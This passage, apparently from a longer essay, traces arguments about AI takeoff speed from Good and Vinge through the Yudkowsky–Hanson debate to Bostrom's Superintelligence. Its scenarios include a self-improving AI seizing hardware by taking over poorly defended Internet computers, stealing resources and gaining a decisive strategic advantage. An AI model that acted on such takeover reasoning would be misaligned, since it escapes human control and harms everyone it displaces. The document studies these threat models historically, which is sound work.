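# From confident predictions of hard takeoff to Bostrom's equation for takeoff speed: what the restatement changed

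## Takeoff speed, start dates and the two authors

In writing on artificial intelligence, a takeoff is the transition from a machine of roughly human ability to one vastly more able than any human. People who expect a takeoff have disagreed for decades about how long it would last. Between 1996 and 2008, the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to improve itself would complete it in hours to months. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom treated the speed as a quantity to estimate, equal to the effort applied to improving a system divided by how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom's version is clearly more cautious, but it is less clear whether that caution changed the advice people drew from the prospect of a fast takeoff about what to do and when.

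A human-level AI can do the usual range of human intellectual work, including chess, research, planning and persuasion, about as well as a person can. The *Superintelligence FAQ* opens by defining a superintelligence as "a mind that is much more intelligent than any human". The route usually proposed from one to the other is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own ability or designs a better successor, and the improved system is then better at making further improvements.

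### Good's argument

The idea is older than either author. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, found Alan Turing suggesting in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, and the statistician I. J. Good writing of an "explosion" in machine design in 1959. The classic statement came in 1965, when Good, who had worked with Turing on early computers, published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. The argument runs as follows:

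1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. Those machines could design better ones in their turn, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

These four steps include no dates or durations. Good did think the first such machine would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century, but the century ended without one. That counts against his date but not against the four steps, which cover only what would follow the machine's arrival, whenever it came.

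The argument is weakest where it moves from the third step to the fourth. A machine that can design a better machine may still need ten years to do it, or may achieve only a slight improvement. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, illustrated the gap with the first nuclear reactor, the pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi started up in Chicago in December 1942. The reaction depended on k, roughly the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced. It dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Fermi's pile ran at k = 1.0006, and because a small share of its neutrons came after a delay, its output doubled every two minutes. If the prompt neutrons, those released without delay, had given the same k on their own, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast.

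Yudkowsky said he wasn't arguing by analogy here, and rightly, since uranium doesn't redesign itself. But the example shows that a process can feed on itself without being fast. A self-improving AI might even fall below the threshold. If each further gain in ability takes exponentially more work than the last, the gains shrink and the process stalls, an outcome Yudkowsky called an "intelligence fizzle".

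### Vinge's version

In 1993, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave Good's argument a new date. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, written for a NASA symposium, he predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and added that he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it could come from AI, from large computer networks that "wake up", from people merging closely enough with their computers to count as superhuman, or from biologists improving the brain. He called the event the Singularity, meaning a point past which existing models of the world stop working.

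He expected a fast takeoff by analogy with the advantage humans have over natural selection. Natural selection works through trials in the real world, one generation at a time. Humans can try out possibilities in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such trials even faster would outpace humans by a similar margin, and they could use that speed to make still more intelligent machines.

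The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, read this as the claim that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors involved. He objected that human progress had accelerated enormously over the last hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become vastly faster over the past century without much increase in the rate of progress. Hanson's reading is a little narrow, since Vinge also meant better minds, not just faster ones. Even so, the analogy is better evidence that change would be rapid once superhuman minds were in charge than that the handover itself would be short.

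The phrase people remember from the 1993 paper is "a month or two (or a day or two)". Vinge asks what happens that long after the Singularity arrives, and answers that humanity will be in a "Post-Human era". A reader would fairly conclude that he expected the old order to be gone within weeks, though the phrase isn't quite a forecast of duration. Vinge (2005) was more definite in his conference slides, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, which defined a soft takeoff as one that lasts years, with even its beginning and end open to dispute, and a hard takeoff as one that might last less than 100 hours and give no obvious warning.

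Vernor Vinge told the interviewer David Orban in 2008 that most of his friends thought a takeoff of about a hundred hours terribly unlikely. Vinge didn't predict one either, but he could imagine it and found it less implausible than they did. *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024) includes the transcript, in which he supports the possibility with the Slammer worm, malicious software that he recalled reaching nearly every vulnerable machine in the world in about 20 minutes. This is weak support, because the worm copied finished code onto existing machines. It shows how fast a capable program could spread, but doesn't show how fast a program could become capable.

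Vinge's 1993 paper also distinguishes two kinds of superhuman mind, either of which could mark the end of a takeoff. "Weak superhumanity" is a human-like mind running at high speed. At a million times human speed, it would live through a year in about half a minute. "Strong superhumanity" is a mind of a better kind. Vinge doubted that speed alone would produce one, since a dog's mind run very fast for a thousand years might never arrive at a single human insight. Two people can therefore agree on every event and still report different takeoff durations, because one considers the takeoff complete when the fast mind appears and the other when the better one does.

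### When, how long, and who

"How soon will AI take off?" can refer to at least two things: the start date, which is when a takeoff begins, and the duration, which is the time from human-level ability to strong superintelligence. People often switch from one to the other when arguing about takeoff.

Suppose two forecasters are writing in the year 2000. Anna expects human-level AI in 2090 and superintelligence a week later. Ben expects human-level AI in 2020 and superintelligence in 2060. Anna is the one who believes in a hard takeoff, though most people would call Ben more excitable because he expects human-level AI seventy years sooner. Anna has ninety years to prepare before human-level AI arrives, but only a week to study it before superintelligence. Ben has twenty years to prepare and then forty to study it. A safety method that needs a year of testing on a human-level machine can therefore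 work only in Ben's scenario. A decade of disappointing AI research would be a reason to push both start dates back, but no particular reason for Anna to stop expecting a one-week takeoff.

A takeoff's start date and speed may be causally linked, though this is a separate claim that needs its own argument. A later start could leave more idle computing power for a new system to take over, which would shorten the takeoff. LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky founded in 2009, lists large "overhangs" of this kind among his reasons for expecting a hard takeoff.

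Locality is the claim that a single project or machine makes the sudden gain in a takeoff, while the rest of the world stays roughly where it was. It matters because a project that pulled ahead alone might gain a lead large enough to dominate everyone else, which Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage.

In 2013, Yudkowsky described two possibilities. In one, which he attributed roughly to Hanson, any single AI is small compared with an economy of seven billion people, so progress in AI comes mostly from the world at large, and human-level machines gradually raise the growth rate of the whole economy. In the other, the first system to get sustained returns from improving itself rewrites its own software, buys or steals much more hardware, and gets too far ahead for anyone else to catch up. People call this second scenario a "hard takeoff" or "FOOM".

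The ordinary use of "hard takeoff" packs speed and locality together. LessWrong's definition asks for an increase in capability that is abrupt and also local, over minutes, days or months. Yet the two can come apart. On Hanson's view the world economy might double every month to every year, which is frantic by any historical standard and not local at all. Vinge's own favourite is a cleaner case. When he ranked the possible futures in a message to a mailing list, Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, put first a "very hard takeoff with fine-grained distribution", in which superhuman intelligence arises quickly out of a great many small connected devices. That is about as fast as a takeoff gets, and no single project owns it. (Second on his list was no Singularity at all, because programmers never learn to manage the complexity of large software.)

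### Yudkowsky and Bostrom

Vinge sent that message to a group that included both authors. Yudkowsky, born in Chicago in 1979, left school after eighth grade because of chronic ill health and never went back. According to a profile in DT Next, he read science fiction, taught himself computer science and joined the Extropians, an online circle of transhumanists, futurists who hope to use technology to move beyond the limits of the human body and mind. He later founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and from the mid-2000s did much of his writing on blogs.

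Bostrom, born in Sweden in 1973, came to the same subject through academia. He co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, completed a doctorate in philosophy at the London School of Economics in 2000, and directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford from 2005 until it closed in 2024.

The two had taken part in the same discussions well before that. In 1998 Hanson asked 34 people for comments on Vinge's idea. The invitation list, which Hanson printed with *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, includes Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the elderly I. J. Good. Thirteen people replied, Bostrom and Yudkowsky among them. Vinge answered each of them, and the argument then moved to the Extropians' mailing list for two weeks in September. Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute when he wrote his history, credits that list with hundreds of discussions whose ideas Bostrom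 and Yudkowsky later developed in public. Where Bostrom in 2014 agrees with Yudkowsky in 2008, their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if they had reached the conclusion independently, because there is at least some chance that both got it from the same conversations.

### When a restatement changes an argument

People who cared about claims about takeoff speed mostly wanted them as premises for practical conclusions. Yudkowsky made this connection in 2013, when he argued that there is no point in acting to prevent something unless it would otherwise tend to happen. So a reader can ask whether Bostrom's restatement changes the recommended action, the date for acting, or only the degree of confidence.

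Takeoff speed alone never determines what action to recommend. Good and Vinge both expected an intelligence explosion, from much the same premise about self-improving machines, but gave nearly opposite advice. Good wrote in 1965 that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Vinge wanted to steer towards a soft takeoff by putting more work into amplifying human intelligence, so that people could keep up with events. Restating the speed claim changes a recommendation only if the recommendation depended on speed, which has to be checked case by case.

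The deadline for beginning to prepare depends on both when takeoff starts and how long it lasts. If adequate preparation takes ten years, Anna, with her one-week takeoff, must begin by 2080, ten years before any human-level machine exists. Ben can begin as late as 2050, after thirty years' experience with such machines. A restatement that lengthens the expected takeoff from a week to several decades can move preparation from before the takeoff to the middle of it, even if the start date doesn't change.

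Not knowing the start date is a different matter, and it needn't delay preparation. The Singularity Institute said it did not know exactly when an intelligence explosion would come, but it wanted to work on the consequences anyway. Good had argued in 1970 that even a small chance of an early arrival made it worth discussing safeguards at once, because so much was at stake.

The remaining change is in confidence, where it is easiest to mistake a change of tone for a change of argument. Suppose that preparing in advance costs c and averts a loss L, but only if the takeoff is fast, which has probability p. Preparing is worthwhile when p is greater than c/L. If the loss is a hundred times the cost, the threshold is 1%, so a writer whose confidence in a fast takeoff falls from 95% to 50% has conceded a great deal about the world but should still give the same advice. The threshold rises if the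 preparation might not work, or if the money could do more good elsewhere. If the preparation has a one-in-ten chance of success, the threshold is 10%, and for someone choosing between several good causes, the fall from 95% to 50% might change the choice.

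## What Yudkowsky claimed about speed, 1996 to 2013

Yudkowsky estimated that a takeoff would last four years in 1996, an hour to a year in 1998, and weeks or hours in 2008. Ten days after giving the 2008 estimate, he added that his argument would still hold if a takeoff took two years. He was always more confident that a takeoff would be fast than he was in any one number, and his reasons for expecting a fast takeoff changed more than that conclusion did.

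### The halving series

In November 1996, at seventeen, Yudkowsky put an essay called "Staring into the Singularity" on the web. *Sites* (Yudkowsky 1996), his mailing-list announcement of the essay, described it as an attempt to convey how incomprehensible beings smarter than humans would be. He accompanied this earliest version of his speed claim with an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

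The essay's main argument about speed concerns computer hardware. Suppose that human engineers double the speed of computers every two years, and that computers then become as capable as the engineers and take over the job. Their first doubling takes two years. They now think twice as fast, so they get through the next two years' worth of thinking in one calendar year, the next in six months, and the next in three. The total is

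2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

and at the end of the fourth year computing power is infinite. After ten doublings the machines would be running 1,024 times as fast as at the start, and the eleventh would take about 17 hours.

In the version Hanson quoted in 1998, Yudkowsky expected human-equivalent computers around 2035. In a later revision, he moved the date fourteen years earlier, to 2021, but left the series and its duration unchanged.

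Yudkowsky called this projection pessimistic because it counted only faster thinking, not better thinking. But it is very optimistic in assuming that every doubling takes the same two years of thought, however many came before. If each doubling took twice as much thought as the last, the extra difficulty would cancel the extra speed, and computer speed would keep doubling every two years.

Hanson thought the passage was the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth, and he tried to work out what drove the rate of progress in it. If it was the thinking of humanity as a whole, hardware should have been improving during the long period when the population was growing but there were almost no computers. If it was the thinking of hardware researchers, doubling times should have shrunk as the field grew. Hanson believed they hadn't, though he had no figures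 and asked whether anyone else did. He also doubted that adding researchers in 1700 could have advanced computing much.

These are good objections to the idea that progress rises in proportion to the amount of thinking, but they are weaker when the extra thinking comes from faster thinkers rather than more of them. A thousand extra engineers duplicate one another's work and sit in meetings. One engineer running a thousand times faster has neither problem, so the effect of adding people may understate the effect of adding speed.

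### An hour to a year

Hanson posted his critique on 18 September 1998, near the end of a two-week discussion of Vinge's ideas on the Extropians' list. When the discussion began, Hanson had identified timing as the central issue. He wrote that most thoughtful people would admit that superhuman AI might transform the world beyond recognition over the next billion years, but that Vinge was claiming it would do so over a few years. Most of the exchange with Yudkowsky consisted of e-mail replies, so their titles begin with *Re*.

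In *Re*, a message of 17 September, Yudkowsky (1998) hypothesized that a transhuman intelligence would follow "a very fast trajectory" from around five times to billions of times human intelligence, gaining nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) on the way. Hanson had asked which known growth processes Yudkowsky would accept as relevant, and offered a long list that included the evolution of the biosphere, the growth of cities and progress in AI research. Yudkowsky answered, "None, of course." He said the valid reasons for his hypothesis were accessible only to people with technical knowledge.

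In this message, Yudkowsky had almost no doubt that a Singularity would be fast, but he was less sure that humanity would get one at all. He said his theory was advanced enough to disprove things but not to prove them, yet he called a slow, humanly understandable transition "both impossible and unimaginative". He also listed several outcomes that he had no argument against, including nuclear war and a superintelligence that commits suicide, and he called a strong Singularity the most likely result only if none of them happened.

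The next day, Yudkowsky gave up most of the halving series. In *Re*, his answer to Hanson's critique, he explained that he had meant it to illustrate positive feedback, not to serve as a technical argument (Yudkowsky, 1998). He said it wasn't plausible as an actual scenario, and that nothing justified assuming that the doublings would continue forever or that AIs would have exactly human abilities. He still considered it a minimum case, since it ignored nanotechnology, quantum computing and gains in the quality of thought.

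Yudkowsky also thought that, with computing power equal to a human brain's and "the assistance of a Manhattan Project", he could himself build an intelligence with transhuman scientific and technological abilities "inside of five years". With much less computing power, he thought he would need perhaps ten years and a good part of the Internet. He expected the Singularity to follow "somewhere between one hour and one year later".

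The five years are development time. Only the range of an hour to a year is a claim about takeoff speed, and a year is nearly nine thousand times as long as an hour. Yudkowsky based the five years on his own knowledge of programming and cognitive science. For the length of the takeoff, he relied on what he called "my amateur's grasp of fast infrastructures" and on the assurances of Eric Drexler, the engineer who made nanotechnology famous.

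Hanson (1998) replied in under two hours. In *Re*, he called the halving series "by far the most technical argument" about timing that he had found on Yudkowsky's web pages. He objected that Yudkowsky had to defend the series if he wanted people to accept it as a lower bound on future growth, and that what Yudkowsky had posted since was "suggestive prose".

In his next reply, *Re*, Yudkowsky (1998) declined to supply anything more mathematical. He said that he could fake up a graph from past trends in computing power and the record of economic revolutions, but that it would be a statistical lie. He had "enough confidence" in his rough models and would not dress them in "impressive mathematical uniforms they are not entitled to wear". This was honest, but it meant that nobody else could check why his answer was an hour or a year and not fifteen years.

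Greg Burch, another member of the list, suggested that people understood intelligence too poorly for the rigour Hanson wanted. Hanson (1998) disagreed in *Re*, arguing that economists and others knew a good deal about how intelligence helps economies grow and technology improve, and that people with intuitions about a Singularity hadn't tried to state them in those terms. Hanson had attempted something similar that June, in a paper on what explosive economic growth would take. According to its abstract in *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts*, historical trends suggested that the world economy might switch to a much faster mode of growth in about 150 years. He left open whether some new technology could bring the switch forward.

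### The bottleneck and the snap

The reasoning behind Yudkowsky's rough models is easier to follow in *Singularity Analysis*, a web page from the same year (Yudkowsky, 1998). It answers the transhumanist philosopher Max More, who was sure that human-level AI would come but doubted that it would immediately become drastically more intelligent. Yudkowsky thought More's doubt was the best objection anyone had raised, and he subtitled his answer "A Series of Educated Guesses".

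Yudkowsky described a self-improving AI by three quantities. Power is its computing power. Efficiency is how much intelligence it gets out of a given amount of power. Intelligence is the result, and a more intelligent AI can rewrite its own code to run more efficiently. In the short term power is fixed, so the outcome depends on how much each gain in intelligence raises efficiency. Suppose an AI becomes 10% more intelligent, and each gain leads to another half its size. It gains 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, and levels off about 20% above where it began. If each gain instead leads to another at least as large, the process keeps itself going. He called the threshold for this the "Transcend Point".

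Yudkowsky expected an AI to get stuck below human level, at the stage where it could tune existing code but didn't understand its own design well enough to write code for new abilities. EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, was a precedent. It revised its own rules of thumb and then ran out of improvements to make. Once an AI got past that stage, Yudkowsky expected "a sharp snap upwards" that would carry it through the human level without a pause. He also thought the label "human-equivalent" was misleading, because an AI with every human ability would also have machine speed. It would be as if the chess champion Garry Kasparov could wonder about a move and have a million positions examined in a fraction of a second.

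Yudkowsky conceded several times on the page that More could be right. He noted that all humans have roughly the same intelligence, and that this might be because there is a bottleneck at our level for everyone. He answered that a simpler process under genetic control, not human intelligence, wires human brains, so the human plateau is poor evidence about where an AI that redesigns itself would stop.

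In 1998 he also conceded that if the three quantities stood in exactly the right relation, an AI could stay at human level for years, through two or three more doublings of computing power, before it broke through. "I think ten years is the upper limit," he wrote. So by his own account, a takeoff measured from human-level ability might last ten years. His estimate of an hour to a year covered a later period, which began once the AI was already transhuman.

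### The 2008 debate

Yudkowsky later declared everything he had written up to 2002 completely obsolete, so his early texts show what he believed then and shouldn't count against his later arguments. He made the better version of his case in late 2008, while debating Hanson for several weeks on the blog Overcoming Bias. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts in book form.

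He defined the claim on 1 December, in a post called "Recursive Self-Improvement". He wrote that at some point in the development of AI, "we are likely to see a fast, local increase in capability", and by fast he meant "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". By the end of this increase, the AI would be able to quickly produce technology that would take humans decades. His slogan in 1996 had been to ask what happens to the doubling of computer power once computers do the research. It now sounded "horrifyingly naive" to him, and he kept only its underlying idea, that the future contains a feedback loop that the past does not.

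In the same post he divided the rate at which an AI develops into three parts: how many good improvements are within reach, how much computing power and other resources the AI can devote to finding them, and how well it uses those resources. These are close to the quantities in the ratio of effort to difficulty that Bostrom published six years later, but Yudkowsky didn't combine them into a formula.

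He published the main argument, "Hard Takeoff", the next day. It begins with a $100 bond that pays 10% a year. An owner who spends the interest collects $300 over thirty years, while one who uses it to buy more bonds gains about $1,645. Spending the interest gives a straight line, y = mt, while reinvesting it gives dy/dt = my, whose solution is the exponential y = e^(mt). Yudkowsky argued that reinvesting output changes the kind of growth as well as the amount.

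He then looked at two periods of history without this kind of feedback. For millions of years, natural selection put roughly constant pressure on brains, and they improved at a steady or slightly rising rate. It didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. After that, with brains more or less fixed, people accumulated knowledge and technology at an exponential rate or faster. Yudkowsky didn't see progress tailing off in either period.

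An AI that rewrites its own thinking would be improving the process that makes the improvements. Yudkowsky expected that either each improvement would add too little to the next and progress would stop, or the improvements would compound and the AI would go "FOOM", his term for a very rapid rise in capability. He illustrated the first outcome with a compiler (a program that translates other programs into machine code) that optimizes itself once, runs 50% faster and never improves again. For progress to happen at a speed humans could follow, returns would have to diminish at just the right rate, which Yudkowsky compared to flying through an "extremely narrow soft-takeoff keyhole".

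Yudkowsky left some room for doubt. On 1 December he wrote that he wanted to say history had ruled the keyhole out, but he allowed "small conceivable loopholes". All the curves might change just past the point people know about, or deliberate design might meet diminishing returns where blind evolution had met none. In "Hard Takeoff" he called a soft takeoff only "unlikely".

The loophole about deliberate design doesn't look very small. Unlike evolution, designers can see which improvements are easy and make those first, so they should expect the remaining ones to be harder. Yudkowsky thought this was a fairy tale made up to give a comfortable answer, and he asked why the easy improvements should run out at the human level and not far above it. That is a fair reply to someone who expects progress to stop at the human level. But returns could also diminish gradually, so that progress never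 stops but each step takes longer than the one before. The bond doesn't support his case either, since its growth neither peters out nor explodes. It doubles about every seven years, and would double more slowly at a lower interest rate.

### Overhangs, thresholds and the missing curve

The rest of "Hard Takeoff" gives reasons to expect sudden jumps even if self-improvement alone would be slow. One is an overhang of computing power. Yudkowsky imagined an AI running on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make the changes it has already planned. It then takes over poorly defended computers on the Internet, or perhaps just rents more. He supposed that 10,000 times as much computing power might make its progress only ten times as fast, which by simple division would still leave five years' work. But every later improvement would also run on 10,000 times the hardware, and he thought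 this could turn a fading process into a self-sustaining one, as adding uranium does in a reactor. He pointed out that hominid brains grew about fivefold in five million years, whereas a successful AI might spread to five thousand times its hardware in five minutes.

Yudkowsky saw another overhang in processor speed. A processor of the time ran at two billion cycles a second, while a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second. People didn't know how to use the faster hardware for thinking, so thinking might speed up abruptly once someone found out how.

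Yudkowsky also suspected that there were thresholds in ability. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA and have similar brain anatomy, but only humans build cities, so general intelligence may become far more powerful when its last part is added. He said this only "lightly suggests" a threshold, because the two lineages have been separate long enough for many changes to add up. He most expected a jump when an AI could do AI theory, or as he put it, rewrite the field's standard textbook. Such an AI could redesign everything about itself. He guessed, "untrustworthily, but I don't know what else to trust", that this ability would appear at around the human level.

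Yudkowsky concluded that a takeoff would involve too many jumps and bottlenecks for mathematics to predict its course quantitatively. He said he would "stick to qualitative predictions", and his prediction was "AI go FOOM".

One commenter, Phil Goetz, objected that if Yudkowsky couldn't predict the curve, he should admit that he didn't know what would happen. Goetz argued that Yudkowsky wasn't entitled to call the keyhole unlikely, or to say that a takeoff might last an hour or a day but not six months. He added that if an AI had to reach the textbook-writing stage before taking off, people might have years or decades of warning.

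Yudkowsky replied that these were different problems. At the time, astronomers thought the asteroid Apophis might hit Earth if it first passed through a small region of space, which they also called a keyhole. They could estimate the size of that region without knowing exactly where Apophis would go. Similarly, he argued, the speeds humans find comfortable are a small part of the possible range, just as livable temperatures are rare in a universe made mostly of near-vacuum and the insides of stars.

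The reply is half right. Someone can know that a target is small without knowing where the arrow will land. But a small target is hard to hit only if the arrow could easily land elsewhere, and judging that takes some idea of how the possible landing places are spread out. Astronomers had measurements of Apophis's orbit and knew how far off they might be. Yudkowsky had his two stretches of history, and by his own account neither contained the feedback loop that mattered. The reply also leaves Goetz's other complaint standing, because a narrow keyhole is no reason to expect a takeoff of a day over one of six months. (Yudkowsky had a separate argument that large jumps are the safer thing to plan for, and that one doesn't need the keyhole.)

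On 3 December he was more specific about what would count against him. He said a self-modifying AI should not climb from stupidity to the level of a very smart human and then stop. Nor should programmers be able to raise an AI that mostly doesn't modify itself smoothly through human level to slightly beyond a very smart human, without an explosion. If such an AI rose smoothly to average human ability, he would take that as "a hit against me to some degree". These are the most testable statements he made in the debate, and none gives a time in hours or weeks.

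### Hanson's objections

Hanson argued mostly from precedent. He opened the debate by imagining a company called UberTool, which collects tools that are good for improving one another, keeps the improvements secret, and plans to emerge when it can dominate most of the world's industries. He observed that tools have always helped to make better tools, but that a burst of mutual improvement has changed the growth rate of the world economy at most three times in history. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that UberTool would be the fourth such case.

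The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools for thinking. Engelbart had the right idea early, and in 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet the tools never made the team radically more productive, even at making tools, and by the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding. Hanson thought this was because useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, as well as a few big ones. He made the same point about cities in 2010. Nobody expects a genius with a theory of cities to build one that suddenly outclasses New York, because a city works well by getting many details right, and Hanson thought minds were similar.

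Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak. Better software helped the team, but its members still thought with the same brains, whereas an AI could change the part that does the thinking. This is a real difference, and Hanson's precedents can't show how much it matters because none of them includes it. Hanson argued that it is far too easy to invent new concepts for distant events, so people should first show that a concept works on familiar ones. Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have foreseen the rise of humans using only concepts that had been shown to work before humans existed. Hanson admitted that some imaginary observers might not have had enough evidence.

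The disagreement is sharpest in Hanson's post "What Core Argument?", written near the end of their debate. Hanson wrote that a loop of mutual improvement can produce a FOOM only if it is much stronger than everything that damps it. Yudkowsky had pointed to the brain's many flaws as a sign that there was plenty of room above the human level, and estimated that scientists could think at least a thousand times faster just by avoiding wasted effort. Hanson agreed that better designs probably existed, but said this was no evidence about how quickly anyone could find them. He compared it to being able to tell that a car's bumper is too heavy without knowing how to make a car.

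Neither man could resolve this by argument alone, since it turns on how hard the improvements are to find.

Hanson also tried to estimate the size of the jump. He rounded the world's population to the nearest power of ten, ten billion, and reckoned that a machine able to take over the world would need roughly ten billion times the capacity of one person. It would presumably start with far less than one person's capacity. Yudkowsky replied with his own rough estimates. He expected that it would take "some number of years" to push an AI up to its critical point, and that the AI would then improve between a hundredfold and a millionfold before it had nanotechnology, and further after that.

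On 11 December, in "What I Think, If Not Why", Yudkowsky listed his positions without defending them. He noted that a two-gigahertz processor performs about 10¹⁵ consecutive operations in a week and about 10¹⁹ in a century. He called that range "a narrow window" and thought a takeoff would probably be quicker than humans would like. But he didn't think his core argument depended on a one-week takeoff, and wrote that one lasting two years "will still carry the weight of the argument".

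That was a large concession, because ten days earlier he had defined "fast" by contrast with years. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year in which to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that they were still talking about a local takeoff, and that keeping a project secure for two years might be difficult but was "hardly unheard-of". A one-week takeoff is dangerous because nobody has time to respond, but a two-year takeoff is dangerous only if secrecy keeps the people who could respond from finding out, or the project's long lead leaves them unable to act when they do.

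### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* in 2013, a year before Bostrom's book. He agreed with the researcher Anders Sandberg that people had proposed several formulas for sharp speedups in economic or technological growth, but said that hardly anyone had tried to formalize Good's intelligence explosion itself. He identified the key issue as returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more intelligence a system gains when it uses its intelligence to become larger, faster or better designed.

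This is the question Hanson had been pressing since 1998, and Yudkowsky now treated it as open. He wanted people on each side to write down the curves they believed in, relating investment to return, and to say which curves history had already ruled out. He had refused to draw such a graph in 1998 because it would be a lie, and in 2008 because reality would be too jumpy. The new proposal is partly compatible with both refusals, since a curve too imprecise to date an event can still rule out a theory, but by asking for the curves he accepted that their shape was in doubt.

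Yudkowsky still thought the evolution of human brains was evidence against steeply diminishing returns, at least up to the human level, and he still took a local FOOM seriously. But he now treated its speed as dependent on a rate of return that he was asking other people to help him estimate.

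## What Bostrom wrote about speed, from 1998 to Superintelligence

By 2013 Yudkowsky had moved from a confident forecast towards an open question about rates of return, whereas Bostrom grew more confident over time. Around the turn of the century Bostrom expected superintelligence to follow human-level AI fairly soon, but he gave no figure in hours or weeks and saw no clear way to predict whether self-improvement would speed up or peter out. By 2014 he thought a takeoff would probably be explosive.

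### The early papers

Bostrom's boldest early claims were about when superintelligence would arrive. In *Predictions from Philosophy?*, Bostrom (1997) put the chance of superintelligence within forty years at more than 50%. He gave his reasons in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998), where he estimated that matching a human brain would take between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations a second. If computers kept doubling in speed every twelve to eighteen months, the fastest machines would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024.

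Bostrom headed that paper's short section on speed "Once there is human-level AI there will soon be superintelligence", and gave several reasons. AIs would help build better AIs. Funding would rise, because each further improvement would be worth so much more. One AI could copy another's skills without repeating its training. And even if nobody improved the software, faster chips would make the AI think faster. If chip speed doubled every eighteen months, the AI would think eight times as fast after four and a half years. This part of his case for "soon" did not depend on self-improvement, and it gave a takeoff measured in years.

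Over the next ten years Bostrom added four postscripts, mostly about hardware and the start date. In 2005 he noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed the lower estimate of the brain's computing power, though there seemed to have been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. In 2008 he explained that he had outlined a case for superintelligence by 2033, not a forecast, and that he would put the chance below 50%. He left the passage on speed alone, which was reasonable because it didn't depend on the start date. If anything, the 2005 note points towards a faster takeoff, because on the lower estimate the hardware for a human-level mind already existed and only the software was missing.

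In 1998, Hanson organized a discussion of Vinge's idea. In his comments for it, Bostrom complained that people used "the singularity" for three separate claims. *Verticality* is the claim that technological progress becomes extremely fast, *superintelligence* that someone creates AI beyond the human level, and *unpredictability* that people can know almost nothing about what comes afterwards. A person can accept any one and reject the others.

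Bostrom doubted that events would be unpredictable, and pointed out that if they were, nobody would have any reason to try to steer them. He was more willing to imagine extreme speed. He thought a superintelligence should be able to develop nanotechnology quickly, and that without nanotechnology the Earth would presumably not become a giant computer "in a few days", which implies that with it, the Earth might. But those few days come after superintelligence exists, so they are not an estimate of how long a takeoff would last.

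In *FAQ* (Bostrom, 1998), a mailing-list message from August 1998, Bostrom advised people to think hard about superintelligence before anyone developed it. He made no claim there about takeoff speed, and his advice didn't depend on one.

His most careful early statement is in *When Machines Outsmart Humans* (Bostrom, 2000), which the journal *Futures* published in 2003. He predicted "with great confidence" that machines would go on from human level to far beyond it, but called the timescale somewhat uncertain. If chips doubled in speed every two years, then within fourteen years (seven doublings) of human-level AI there could be machines thinking over a hundred times as fast as people. He expected the period in which humans and machines were roughly matched to be brief. He saw "no clear way of predicting" whether the feedback loop would produce superintelligence within a short time, or whether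 researchers would use up the easy improvements and find each further one harder.

Bostrom's confidence and his agnosticism are compatible, because faster chips would make the machines faster than humans even if research on their software stalled. But he was not predicting a hard takeoff.

The philosopher David Chalmers put the argument in conditional form in a 2010 article, "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis". He argued that there will be human-level AI before long, by which he meant within centuries. If there is human-level AI, AI more intelligent than any human will follow soon after. If that happens, AI as far above the brightest human as the brightest human is above a mouse will follow soon after. He qualified every step with "absent defeaters", which covers such things as a disaster or a decision not to build the machines. The later steps depend on increases in intelligence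 bringing proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. This is close to the return on reinvestment that Yudkowsky asked people to estimate in 2013, and Chalmers could state the argument without specifying a timescale of weeks or hours.

### Three classes of takeoff

The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* traces *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) to ideas Bostrom had met two decades earlier as a transhumanist. In the book he distanced himself from transhumanist vocabulary, giving up the word "singularity" on page 2 because people had used it in so many senses and it had acquired techno-utopian associations. He kept "intelligence explosion", and devoted chapter 4 (pages 62 to 77) to how fast such an explosion would proceed.

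The chapter begins by separating the date a takeoff starts from how long it lasts. A takeoff starts when a machine reaches the "human baseline", the intellectual ability of a representative adult who has the information and technology available in a developed country. Later the machine may reach the "civilization baseline", the combined ability of all humanity. The takeoff ends at strong superintelligence, which is vastly above even that, so a machine could match all of humanity combined and still not have completed its takeoff.

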